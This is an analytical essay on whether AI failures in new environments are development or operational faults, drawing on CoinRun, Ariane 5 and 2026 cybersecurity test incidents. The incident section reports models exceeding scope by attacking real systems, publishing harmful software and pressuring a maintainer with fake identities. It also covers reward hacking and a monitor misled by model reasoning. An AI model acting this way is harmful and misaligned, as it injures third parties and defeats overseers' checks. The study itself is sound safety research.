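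Classing unfamiliar conditions as operational faults makes the system around the model responsible for catching them, which is sensible because nobody can retrain a model in mid-flight. Delseny and colleagues divide operating conditions into nested zones. In the innermost zone the model delivers the expected service, and in the next it is robust enough to handle the conditions. Beyond that the model fails, and only the surrounding system can prevent a wider failure, for instance through a monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs and switches control to a simpler program. In 2021 the group considered such monitors a research topic, with no guarantee of reliability.

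But where to put the defence is a different question from where the defect came from. Delseny and colleagues also count a designer's choices during development as faults if they could affect safety, and they argue that engineers must treat the training dataset as part of the specification, since data may be the only way to specify what the system should do. If so, a dataset in which every coin lies at the end of the level is an incomplete specification, which is a development fault. The white paper gives some support to both sides.

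The argument from unchanged weights also has a logical weakness. It compares one model in two environments, but one can equally compare two models in one environment. Take the agent that learned to go right and another that learned to go to the coin:

| | Coin at the end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "Go right" | Collects it | Usually misses it |
| "Go to the coin" | Collects it | Collects it |

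In the top row, the outcome depends on the position of the coin, and in the right-hand column it depends on the weights. The failure occurs only with both that position and those weights, so anyone who calls one of them the fault needs a further reason, such as that it was not as it should have been.

Conventional software has the same problem. Suppose a customer with a very long surname crashes a booking form because the program never checks the length of its input. The fault is the missing check, because the surname is legitimate input. A coin in the middle of a level is similar. If an attacker enters the same string to break in, the attack is an external fault and the missing check is the vulnerability. The anti-expert is closer to this second case.

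### Insufficiencies and triggering conditions

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the main alternative to treating the environment as faulty. It adapts the chain of fault, error and failure using concepts from ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles. Older safety standards deal with malfunctions, in which hardware breaks or software contains a systematic error. ISO 21448 covers *functional insufficiencies*, which are shortcomings that make a system inadequate for some situation even though nothing has malfunctioned. It also covers misuse that developers could reasonably foresee.

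In Burton's account, limitations in the training data or the model's architecture cause an insufficiency. The insufficiency does no harm until certain inputs, called *triggering conditions*, expose it and cause the model to produce an erroneous output. A safety-related failure follows if later processing, such as a plausibility check, doesn't compensate for the error and the system can then take an unsafe action. In the older vocabulary, the insufficiency is a dormant fault and the triggering condition is its activation pattern. For the agent that goes right, the insufficiency is that its objective doesn't depend on where the coin is, and the triggering condition is a coin that isn't where it was in training. A triggering condition can also be a cue that the system is in use and no longer under test.

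This account distinguishes two kinds of safety measure without implying that the environment is defective. Design-time measures, such as more varied training levels, address the causes of the insufficiency, while operational measures, such as the monitors that Delseny and colleagues recommend, keep the remaining errors from doing harm. An engineer can install these monitors and still hold that the fault arose in training.

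Burton lists distribution shift among the *causes* of insufficiencies, though one might expect it among the triggers. This makes sense if the training data differed from the intended use from the beginning. It makes less sense if the world changes after the weights are frozen, because a later change can't have caused a property the weights already had. Alternatively, "insufficiency" can be read as a relation between the model and its surroundings, in the way that a town map becomes insufficient when a new road is built, even though the map hasn't changed.

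### How an unchanged agent can fail the test it passed

Burton does not require a system to be right about every input, since nobody could prove that for a realistic task. ISO 21448 calls for a quantitative acceptance criterion instead. Let $p(i)$ be the probability of meeting input $i$ in the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the designers mean the system to work. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that satisfy the designers' assumptions about the environment, and let $G$ be the set of inputs for which the system's output satisfies the safety guarantee. The system is acceptably safe if

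$$\frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap G} p(i)}{\sum_{i \in A} p(i)} \geq AC.$$

The system must give an acceptable output for at least a share $AC$ of the inputs that satisfy the assumptions, with each input weighted by how often it occurs.

The CoinRun agent illustrates this for a frozen model. Suppose the guarantee is "collects the coin", $AC$ is 99%, and the agent always reaches the end of the level. If every coin is at the end, it scores 100%. Now suppose 10% of the levels have the coin elsewhere, and the agent runs into it by luck in 30% of those. It is fair to call this luck because Shah and colleagues found that their version of the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. The agent then fails in $0.10 \times 0.70 = 7\%$ of all levels. It scores 93% and misses the criterion, although its weights never changed.

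| Levels with the coin elsewhere | Levels failed | Score | Meets 99%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | Yes |
| 1% | 0.7% | 99.3% | Yes |
| 2% | 1.4% | 98.6% | No |
| 10% | 7% | 93% | No |

The agent crosses the acceptance threshold when about 1.4% of levels have changed ($0.01 / 0.70$). Only the environment differs between the rows, but this does not by itself support the operational view, because the acceptance criterion included the input distribution. Whoever accepted the agent judged it together with a particular set of levels.

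Whether the agent meets the criterion depends just as much on the written assumptions. If the designers listed "the coin is at the end of the level" as an assumption, the changed levels don't count in either sum, and the agent scores 100% even though it misses the coin in 7% of the levels it plays.

A rise in the failure rate alone also does not show that the environment contains a fault. Delseny and colleagues consider a model that fails to recognise one obstacle in a thousand. If a car meets about one obstacle a minute in the city, the model fails 0.06 times an hour. If it meets one an hour in the countryside, the model fails 0.001 times an hour. The model fails sixty times as often in the city only because the car meets more obstacles there.

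The changed levels could have appeared in two different ways. In the first, 10% of the levels in use had the coin elsewhere from the first day, but the testers had tried only levels with the coin at the end. The agent was then already inadequate when it was accepted, and the "shift" was a difference between the tests and actual use. A million tests with the coin at the end would not have revealed the problem, but fifty levels drawn from actual use would have had about a 97% chance of exposing at least one failure. In the second, the coin began to appear elsewhere a year after acceptance. Only in this case is there an event *during use* that an engineer could classify as an operational fault.

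In practice it may be hard to tell which of these happened. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise the input distribution for a task as complex as driving. Any measured failure rate is therefore an approximation, and it depends on how often triggering conditions occur, which is unknown.

### Where the new situation comes from

A shift can stay within the declared use environment, go beyond it, or result from the system's own actions. The kind of shift affects which class of fault it suggests, although different kinds can suggest the same class.

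| Source of the new situation | Example | Fault it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Within the declared environment | A rare European road sign | Internal development fault |
| Outside it, because someone moved the system | A European car in China | External operational fault |
| Outside it, because the world changed | A pandemic | Omission in the specification, or an external operational fault |
| The system's own actions | An agent that destroys all the monsters | Internal development fault |

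*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a road sign detector for cars sold in Europe. The detector may miss a rare European sign because few training images showed it, or because the developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score but made the detector worse at recognising that sign. Both are gaps inside the domain for which the developers claimed safety, whereas a Chinese sign lies outside that domain. The two signs may be equally unfamiliar to the model, so a monitor that measures only unfamiliarity can't show whether the developers left a gap or the owner took the car outside the region it was designed for.

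Distribution shift can also begin inside the system. Hodge and colleagues discuss *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input stays the same. Its causes include heavier rain than the designers expected, a camera that starts to produce blurred images, and a module that works in Celsius inside a system that assumes Fahrenheit. The failing camera is an internal operational fault, and the confusion of units is a development fault. All three causes give the model inputs unlike those in training, so knowing that a shift occurred is not enough to tell in which phase the fault arose.

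The pandemic is the hardest case in the table. No one misused the scheduler, and no part of it wore out. For Avižienis and colleagues, leaving a pandemic out of the description of the use environment could be a specification fault, and so a development fault, because people write that description during development. But every description omits something. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war or the fact that quantum computers have not replaced ordinary ones. If every omission counted as a fault, every specification would be faulty and the term would be useless. A better standard is to count only the omission of things the developers could reasonably have foreseen, which is how ISO 21448 limits the misuse it covers. A change that nobody could have foreseen is the strongest candidate for an external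 operational fault, though it may do harm only because of something the system learned in training.

What developers promise determines how much can fall outside the declared environment. Hodge and colleagues observe that for a car that can drive itself anywhere, the domain covers the real world. Nothing is outside that domain, so every shift belongs in the first row of the table unless the system caused it. An assistant sold for any task comes close to this. Developers who claim that a system is general can't easily blame its failures on unusual circumstances.

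Shah and colleagues' game with apples, monsters and shields shows how a system can create its own distribution shift. Each episode starts with five monsters, and a monster that runs into a shielded agent disappears along with the shield. In 200-step tests, the agent trained on 25-step episodes used its shields until no monsters were left, which put it in an unfamiliar situation. Its preference for shields was only partly wrong, since it still gathered some apples. Agents trained on 200-step episodes picked up shields at roughly the rate of a random agent once the monsters were gone.

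The rules and starting contents of the grid were the same in training and in the test. The only outside change was that the researchers let the agent run longer, which would count as an external fault only if the designers had limited runs to 25 steps. A close parallel in ordinary software is what Avižienis and colleagues call *software aging*. A program that never releases the memory it has finished with may run well for an hour and fail after a week, because of conditions its own operation has created. They class the underlying flaw as a development fault, however late the failure comes.

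### The loss of Ariane 5

Components of ordinary software can also fail when their surroundings change, as in the well-documented case of the European rocket Ariane 5. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course after about 40 seconds, broke up and exploded.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss of the rocket to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it worked well. One routine aligned the sensors before launch but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Early in its flight, Ariane 5 reached a considerably higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4, so the value became too large, the conversion failed,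 and the unit shut down, as its specification required. The back-up unit, running identical software, had shut down moments before for the same reason. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

The argument from unchanged weights would apply here almost word for word. The same code had given correct service on one rocket and failed on another, so the change was in the trajectory. Yet the Board attributed the loss of guidance to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system", not to the trajectory. This Day in Aviation's *4 June 1996, 12:34:38 UTC, T + 00:00:39* reproduces the finding.

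How much the code itself was to blame is open to dispute. *An analysis of the Ariane 5 flight 501 failure* (1997) interprets the Board as blaming poor software engineering, and examines the loss from a systems engineering perspective. The Board's own report contains evidence for both sides. The evidence against the code is that engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the variable that caused the failure unprotected because they wrongly believed its value was physically limited or had a wide safety margin.

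There were other problems with its reuse. The routine served no purpose after lift-off. It kept running in flight because of a requirement, more than ten years old, that earlier Ariane rockets be able to restart the countdown quickly if it stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the project kept the feature to avoid changing the software. The project partners also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The supplier was only following its specification when it designed the unit to shut down.

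This dispute doesn't much affect which phase the fault belongs to. Writing the conversion, reusing it and leaving out the trajectory all happened before Ariane 5 flew, so each is a development fault of Ariane 5. The component's earlier use elsewhere doesn't make its reuse an operational fault. Avižienis and colleagues warn that off-the-shelf components, especially those from older systems, may come with unknown faults and incomplete specifications. A company that builds an existing AI model into a new product is in a similar position, because changing the model's environment is the company's own design decision.

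The proposed remedies also concerned development. *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*, published by the European Space Agency, first calls for switching off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off. It then asks for complete tests with realistic input data and as much real equipment as possible.

The comparison with learned objectives has limits. Engineers knew Ariane 5's trajectory in advance, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board judged that a ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the problem. The developers of Alice's scheduler had no such data about the pandemic. The Board also wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which would have revealed the mismatch with the new trajectory. Engineers can derive those limits from the code of a conventional component. But to write the equivalent statement for the CoinRun agent, "works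 only if the coin is at the end", its developers would already have to know what it had learned.

### Keys, locks and dispositions

A debate in philosophy helps explain why both views of the fault seem plausible. A *disposition* is a tendency to do something under certain conditions, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the striking the stimulus condition and the breaking the manifestation. An object can have a disposition it never manifests, so a glass that nobody ever strikes can still be fragile.

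A disposition is *intrinsic* if any exact duplicate of the object would have it too, whatever the duplicate's surroundings. It is *extrinsic* if it depends partly on the object's surroundings. A key's power to open a certain door is extrinsic, because the key loses that power if someone changes the lock, even though the key itself stays the same.

Philosophers disagree about whether extrinsic dispositions exist. David Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic, while Jennifer McKitrick argued that some are extrinsic. In *Against Extrinsic Dispositions*, Park (2017) replies to McKitrick that a disposition is a matter of how an object would interact with another object under a certain condition. On this view, an object keeps its dispositions even in a world that contains nothing else. When the lock in the door is changed, the key keeps its power to open locks of a particular shape.

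A fragile glass in protective packing shows how hard it is to describe a disposition without mentioning the surroundings. One can say that the glass is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing *masks* the disposition. Lewis preferred to say that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. The encyclopedia points out that this allows one to deny that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck. An identical glass without packing clearly is so disposed, so the two glasses would differ only because of their surroundings, which is hard to reconcile with Lewis's own view that dispositions are intrinsic.

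The agent that goes right has both intrinsic and extrinsic properties. Its tendency to run to the end of the level wherever the coin lies is intrinsic, because every copy of the network has it. Its ability to collect the coins is extrinsic, because it also depends on the levels people give it. The agent loses this ability when the coins move, as a key stops opening a door when the lock is changed. The case for an operational fault is that this loss was real and had an outside cause. But the failure also required the tendency to run to the end, which was there throughout, so the fact that the weights didn't change is no evidence that they were sound.

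The same distinction resolves the difficulty with Burton's "insufficiency". If the word means that a model is inadequate for its surroundings, a later change in the world can make a model insufficient, as the new road made the map insufficient. If it means the learned tendency behind the failure, the change can only reveal that tendency. A monitor that blocks the resulting errors does not remove the tendency, just as the packing prevents breakage but leaves the glass fragile.

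Which of the two properties should be called a "fault" depends on what the system was meant to do, not on philosophy. A key that doesn't fit a new lock was defective from the day it was sold if the locksmith promised it would fit any lock the owner might install, but not if the promise covered only the old lock. Alice's scheduler was meant to arrange meetings the way she preferred, and that purpose wasn't limited to restaurants, so its tendency to book restaurants regardless was already a fault before the pandemic activated it. It would not have been a fault if the developers had openly offered the scheduler as a restaurant-booking service.

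## Deciding which fault caused a failure, and what repair follows

When a learned system fails in a new environment, investigators can test both explanations by changing one thing at a time. In an *environment test*, they keep the weights and return the system to the environment where it used to work. In a *weights test*, they keep the new environment and use different weights. If the failure stops, the condition they changed was necessary for it.

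Both tests can succeed on the same failure, because a failure may need both the weights and the environment, as the CoinRun agent's did. Let $F(w, e)$ be 1 if weights $w$ fail in environment $e$, and 0 if they don't. With original weights $w_0$, substitute weights $w_1$, old environment $e_0$ and new environment $e_1$, the results are

$$F(w_0, e_1) = 1, \qquad F(w_0, e_0) = 0, \qquad F(w_1, e_1) = 0.$$

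Other combinations of results point to other conclusions:

| Old environment restored | Other weights substituted | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Failure stops | Failure stops | Weights and environment caused it jointly |
| Failure stops | Failure continues | The new environment defeats every model tried, or all the models share a fault |
| Failure continues | Failure stops | The weights were faulty all along and earlier tests missed it |
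| Failure continues | Failure continues | The cause lies elsewhere, or either cause is enough by itself |

A successful environment test is weak evidence, because a frozen model that passed its acceptance tests did well in the old environment and will usually do well there again. Investigators learn more when the test fails, since they then know to look for something else that changed, or for a failure that had always occurred at a low rate.

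A test that replaces the model's weights shows different things depending on the substitute. A model trained with another random seed shows whether chance in training mattered, and an earlier snapshot can show which stage of training introduced the problem. A retrained model shows whether a particular change in training would have prevented it. The substitute must be able to do the job, because a model that refuses every task would also stop the failure. If models trained with ten new seeds all fail, the original weights may still be at fault, since all ten models may have learned from the same inadequate data.

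Both tests identify necessary conditions. Deciding which of those conditions is a fault still depends on what the system was meant to do.

### The cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into real outside systems, and it found a fourth in August. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. They told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

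The models behaved differently once they were online. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated party's system but stopped when it recognised a real company. An early version of Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon its task, which had become impossible, but the command for doing so didn't work. It also got into a third party's machine.

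Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test). It held that the models attacked real systems because they had been misinformed. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It still named the configuration error as the proximate cause, but found the models' conduct misaligned in two ways. They interpreted evidence in whatever way favoured continuing, and they continued the task even when this could cause harm. The July judgment relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, while the September one also drew on experiments.

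To apply the environment test, an investigator has to say whether the failure is the harm to outsiders or the model's conduct. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. The real connection was necessary for the harm to outsiders, but the model would attempt the same conduct without it. In simulated versions of the exercise, with no real outside systems to reach, Mythos 5 still took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. That rate is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the simulation imitated an open internet and an automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct.

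In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so the failure can't be attributed to an accidental connection. AISI ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs a model acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. But Cyber Daily reports that AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive methods.

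These runs are a rough weights test, because different models faced the same challenge. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 accounted for 43 of the runs and took unsanctioned action in nine (21%). By subtraction, the other models did so in one of 79 runs (about 1%). Mythos 5's weights evidently made a large difference, but a model with different weights can still fail in this way. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* describes another misconfigured test, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a real website that, according to OpenAI, it mistook for part of the simulation.

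### Replays with the same weights

If the models misbehaved only because they had been misinformed, correcting the information should stop the misbehavior. Researchers can check this with a *replay*, in which they edit what a model has seen in the record of a run and restart it from a chosen point. The weights stay the same, so a replay is an environment test that changes one fact at a time.

AISI (2026) announced the results of its replays in October, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers edited that summary just before the point where Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the model was on the real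 internet. A simulator with no internet access then supplied the results of whatever the model did next.

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about its situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in every sample. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25 samples.

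This is strong evidence against the July explanation, at least for Mythos 5. It also fits one part of Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires that the model be capable of the intended goal. Mythos 5 could identify acceptable conduct but acted otherwise while working on the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

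Anthropic's replays of the incident in which Mythos 5 published harmful software gave more mixed results. Signs that the internet was real, present just as the model was about to commit to its plan, increased how often it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% of replays to 88%. But it still acted outside the test in roughly 45% of replays, the same as without those signs. With one line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model no longer published the software by the original route in any replay.

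The placement of the information may explain part of the difference from AISI's result. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had received, while AISI put its additions in a summary of past work. In another of Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope came last, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three further turns since the reminder. The two incidents also involved different tasks, so placement is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

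Other models responded to other changes. Opus 4.7 already recognised that its target was a real company, and further proof barely changed how often it engaged with the company's system (about 69% of unedited replays and 67% with the extra proof). A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and most of that engagement was read-only. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. The internal research model abandoned its task in every replay once it had an approved way to give up, provided the option came soon after its original target disappeared. For these two models, better instructions might have prevented the incidents without retraining.

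### Replays with other weights

Anthropic also replayed the incidents from their records with other Claude models substituted in. From the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its software, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of replays, the later Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in 100%. On the research model's record, however, Opus 5 almost never held back. These replays covered only the next turn, and the substitutes were continuing a course of action that another model had begun. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI incident, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

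Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios from the start and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
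| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look far better, but it is hard to know how much of the difference is real improvement. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. A weights test assumes that both models face the same environment, but a model that recognises the scenario as a test of its conduct is in a different situation from Mythos 5, even if every input is identical. GPT-6 Astra's result has a different problem. In 89% of runs, the model wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it treated them as real.

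A low attack rate does not necessarily mean that a model's weights are sound. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 mostly wrote that attacking was harmful or out of scope. Without those obstacles, GPT-5.5 might attack more often.

The clearest test of the weights in these investigations compared two models trained from the same snapshot, taken midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning. One was the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic trained the other on a wider range of tasks about respecting limits, including some where the goal was impossible and the model earned reward only for accepting this. A grader then scored biased reasoning in simulated scenarios from 1 (best) to 10. The average scores were about 5.2 for the snapshot, 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks.

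Anthropic had prepared a few such tasks before it released Mythos 5. It trained one version with them and one without, and chose the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. That decision, made before release, is unusually concrete evidence for a development fault, but it doesn't fully explain the incidents. The scores measure reasoning in simulations, and Anthropic found no single root cause in the training of Mythos 5.

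It is also uncertain whether the fault was goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, which requires correct feedback. Some of the training tasks were flawed, and Anthropic suspects that *reward hacking*, meaning earning reward in ways the designers did not intend, largely explains why some models leave their test environments more readily than others. To that extent, the fault was goal misspecification. Both are development faults, but they need different repairs, because adding more tasks does little good if the tasks reward the wrong conduct.

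### Matching the repair to the fault

| Verdict | Repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded or left a wrong tendency | Retrain the model | Tendencies that the new tests don't reveal |
| Training left out relevant situations | Widen the training data | Situations that nobody thought to add |
| People used the system outside its intended conditions | Narrow the permitted environment | The tendency, if the limits fail |
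| Somebody set up the environment incorrectly | Correct the configuration | The tendency, in environments that are set up correctly |
| The cause is unknown, or repair will take time | Monitor inputs and actions | The fault itself |

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish *fault removal*, which reduces the number and severity of faults, from *fault tolerance*, which avoids failures while faults are still present. Retraining Mythos 5 and closing the open connection, which was a fault in the test system, would both be fault removal, while monitoring is fault tolerance.

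When two faults jointly cause a failure, repairing either one would have prevented it, so the choice depends on what else each repair prevents. Closing the connection is quick and protects outsiders from every model tested there, including those with undiscovered faults. But it doesn't address Mythos 5's tendency where the model has legitimate internet access, as it did at AISI. Retraining applies wherever the model is used, but it covers only the tendencies that developers know about. AISI concludes that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave, and Anthropic concludes that Claude should behave well even when other protections fail. Both conclusions seem right, and each organisation has been working on the environment as well as studying the models.

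A retrained model also needs tests on situations that the retraining didn't use, because it may have learned only the cases it was retrained on. Hodge and colleagues describe a similar loop for safety-critical systems. If a model fails its tests before deployment, the developers go back to collect more data or redefine its requirements. After deployment, a monitor checks whether the original assumptions still hold, and a written plan specifies what people must do when the monitor raises an alert.

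An input monitor could have been simple here, because replies from the public internet should never have reached the models. Anthropic has since introduced monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly gets online. Monitoring the models' conduct was harder. One existing monitor, which reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

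### Why identical copies share a fault

Engineers often protect a system against hardware faults by running several copies, since two chips seldom wear out at the same time. This doesn't work for a fault that every copy contains. When such a fault makes all the copies fail together, engineers call it a *common-mode failure*. The two identical units on Ariane 5 failed this way. Copies of a frozen model have the same weights and therefore the same learned tendencies.

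Some models choose their outputs partly at random, so copies can differ on a given occasion, but this helps much less than one might hope. Suppose a triggering condition occurs in 1% of tasks, and each copy then fails with probability 0.8 and never fails otherwise. A single copy fails in 0.8% of tasks. Three systems that failed independently at this rate would all fail together with probability

$$0.008^3 \approx 0.0000005,$$

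whereas three copies of the model all fail together with probability

$$0.01 \times 0.8^3 \approx 0.005,$$

which is 10,000 times as high. Taking a majority vote would even make matters slightly worse than using one copy, because at least two of the three fail in about 0.9% of tasks.

The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four separate runs of one exercise, and in all four the model mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Anthropic found these runs by looking for misconduct, so the runs don't give a failure rate, but they show that a mistake can recur in copies that have no contact with each other.

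*Design diversity* means building the versions differently so that they are less likely to share faults. For learned systems, changing the random seed provides a little diversity. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents acquired different colour preferences from the same task, but most still preferred colour to shape. If every version learns from levels with the coin at the end, nothing in training favours pursuing the coin over reaching the end. Greater diversity would require different training data and tasks, and preferably different methods and developers. Even then, the versions may share faults. In AISI's scenarios, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI attempted the same kind of attack. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude that they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one, and other developers' models could have acquired the same tendency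 in the same way.

Dung and Mai (2025) raise this problem for alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Every technique may fail under some conditions, so developers combine several, but the combination is much less useful if the same conditions defeat all of them. For example, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to monitor Mythos 5, and the same argument misled both models. The monitor improved when it no longer saw that argument, which suggests that a checker may need different information, as well as different weights, from the model it checks.

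### What the MIT AI Risk Repository records

Researchers could more easily study which repair suits which fault if databases recorded when causes arise. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from published documents, instead records when a risk occurs, which can be years after somebody introduced its cause. Its timing category has three values: "pre-deployment" for risks that occur before the AI enters use, "post-deployment" for risks that occur afterwards, and "other" for risks whose source gives no clear time.

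This scheme would classify the harm from Alice's scheduler as post-deployment whether the fault came from training or from the pandemic. Coders could also classify similar conduct by Mythos 5 as pre-deployment in one incident and post-deployment in another. In the first, the model published harmful software during a type of test that Anthropic regularly runs before release. The second occurred during AISI's test in July, by which time some organisations already had access to the model. Recording the origin of the cause would require a separate field that allows more than one answer for joint causes.

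## Context and memory: new behaviour from unchanged weights

A frozen model can change its behaviour because its output depends on its *context*, meaning all the input it processes at one time. The context may hold worked examples, the history of a conversation, or notes the system saved in an earlier session. *In-context adaptation* is a change in behaviour that comes from such material while the weights stay fixed. An inspector who compares the weights at acceptance with the weights after a failure will find no difference, even if the system now pursues a new goal.

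### Learning a goal from a prompt or a partner

Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues. In each one, a user wanted the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as $x + y - 3$, and the computer asked for their values before answering. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. When there were none, as in $6 + 2$, it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?", although the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once it knew all the values. Its behaviour fitted the goal "ask at least one question, then answer".

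The ten examples played the same role as the training levels in CoinRun, and none of them distinguished "ask for whatever is unknown" from "always ask something". But Gopher had already been trained. Its weights gave it a general tendency to continue patterns, which is useful with a better prompt, so the natural candidate for the fault is the choice of examples. The phase of that fault depends on when somebody wrote the prompt. It is a development fault if a company tests the prompt and ships it inside a product, and an operational fault if a customer types it in a year later, although the weights are the same in both cases.

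The agent that kept following an "anti-expert" around coloured spheres, despite repeated penalties, had also learned its route after training. The Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022), in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, built this agent to learn a new random order in every episode. With five spheres, an agent that guesses has a 1 in 12 chance of picking a rewarded order. Because the order is random, the weights cannot contain it. The agent keeps it in a memory component that carries information from one step to the next.

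The team wanted to know how much the agent really took from its partner, so they compared its scores with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), for the first half of the episode ($A_{\text{half}}$), and never ($A_{\text{solo}}$). With $E$ as the expert's own score, the measure is

$$CT = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}.$$

An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0, one that follows but forgets scores about 0.75, and one that follows and remembers scores close to 1. The trained agent reached 0.85 on four-sphere tasks in worlds without obstacles. Each task had two equally good orders, one the reverse of the other, and the agent consistently used the one the expert had shown, even after the expert left.

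Training did not test whether the agent could tell a good partner from a bad one, because the training partner knew the right order and following it never reduced the agent's reward. Clearing the agent's memory would remove the wrong route it learned from the anti-expert. But its tendency to follow any partner is in its weights, so it could still learn another wrong route from the next bad partner. Shah and colleagues report that the developers proposed training with a wider range of partners so that the agent becomes selective about which ones it copies.

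### Why identical weights prove little

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that context can have exactly the effect of a change in weights. They study the transformer, the design behind most large language models. In each of its blocks, an attention layer gathers information from the context and passes a vector to an ordinary network, which first multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose the attention layer delivers $a$ without a certain piece of context and $a + \delta$ with it. The network then computes $W(a + \delta)$. It would compute the same thing without that piece of context if its weights were $W + \Delta W$, where

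$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{T}}{\lVert a \rVert^{2}},$$

because $\Delta W\, a = W\delta$. With single numbers in place of vectors, let $W = 2$, $a = 3$ and $\delta = 1$. The context gives $2 \times 4 = 8$. Removing it and raising the weight by $\tfrac{2}{3}$ gives $2\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 = 8$ as well.

Running the model doesn't apply this update to its stored weights. The update varies with the part of the input that the model is processing, and it disappears when the context is removed. The formula also holds for an untrained network, so it doesn't show that the model learns anything sensible from its context. But anyone who would count $\Delta W$ as a change to the system has little reason not to count a paragraph of text that has the same effect.

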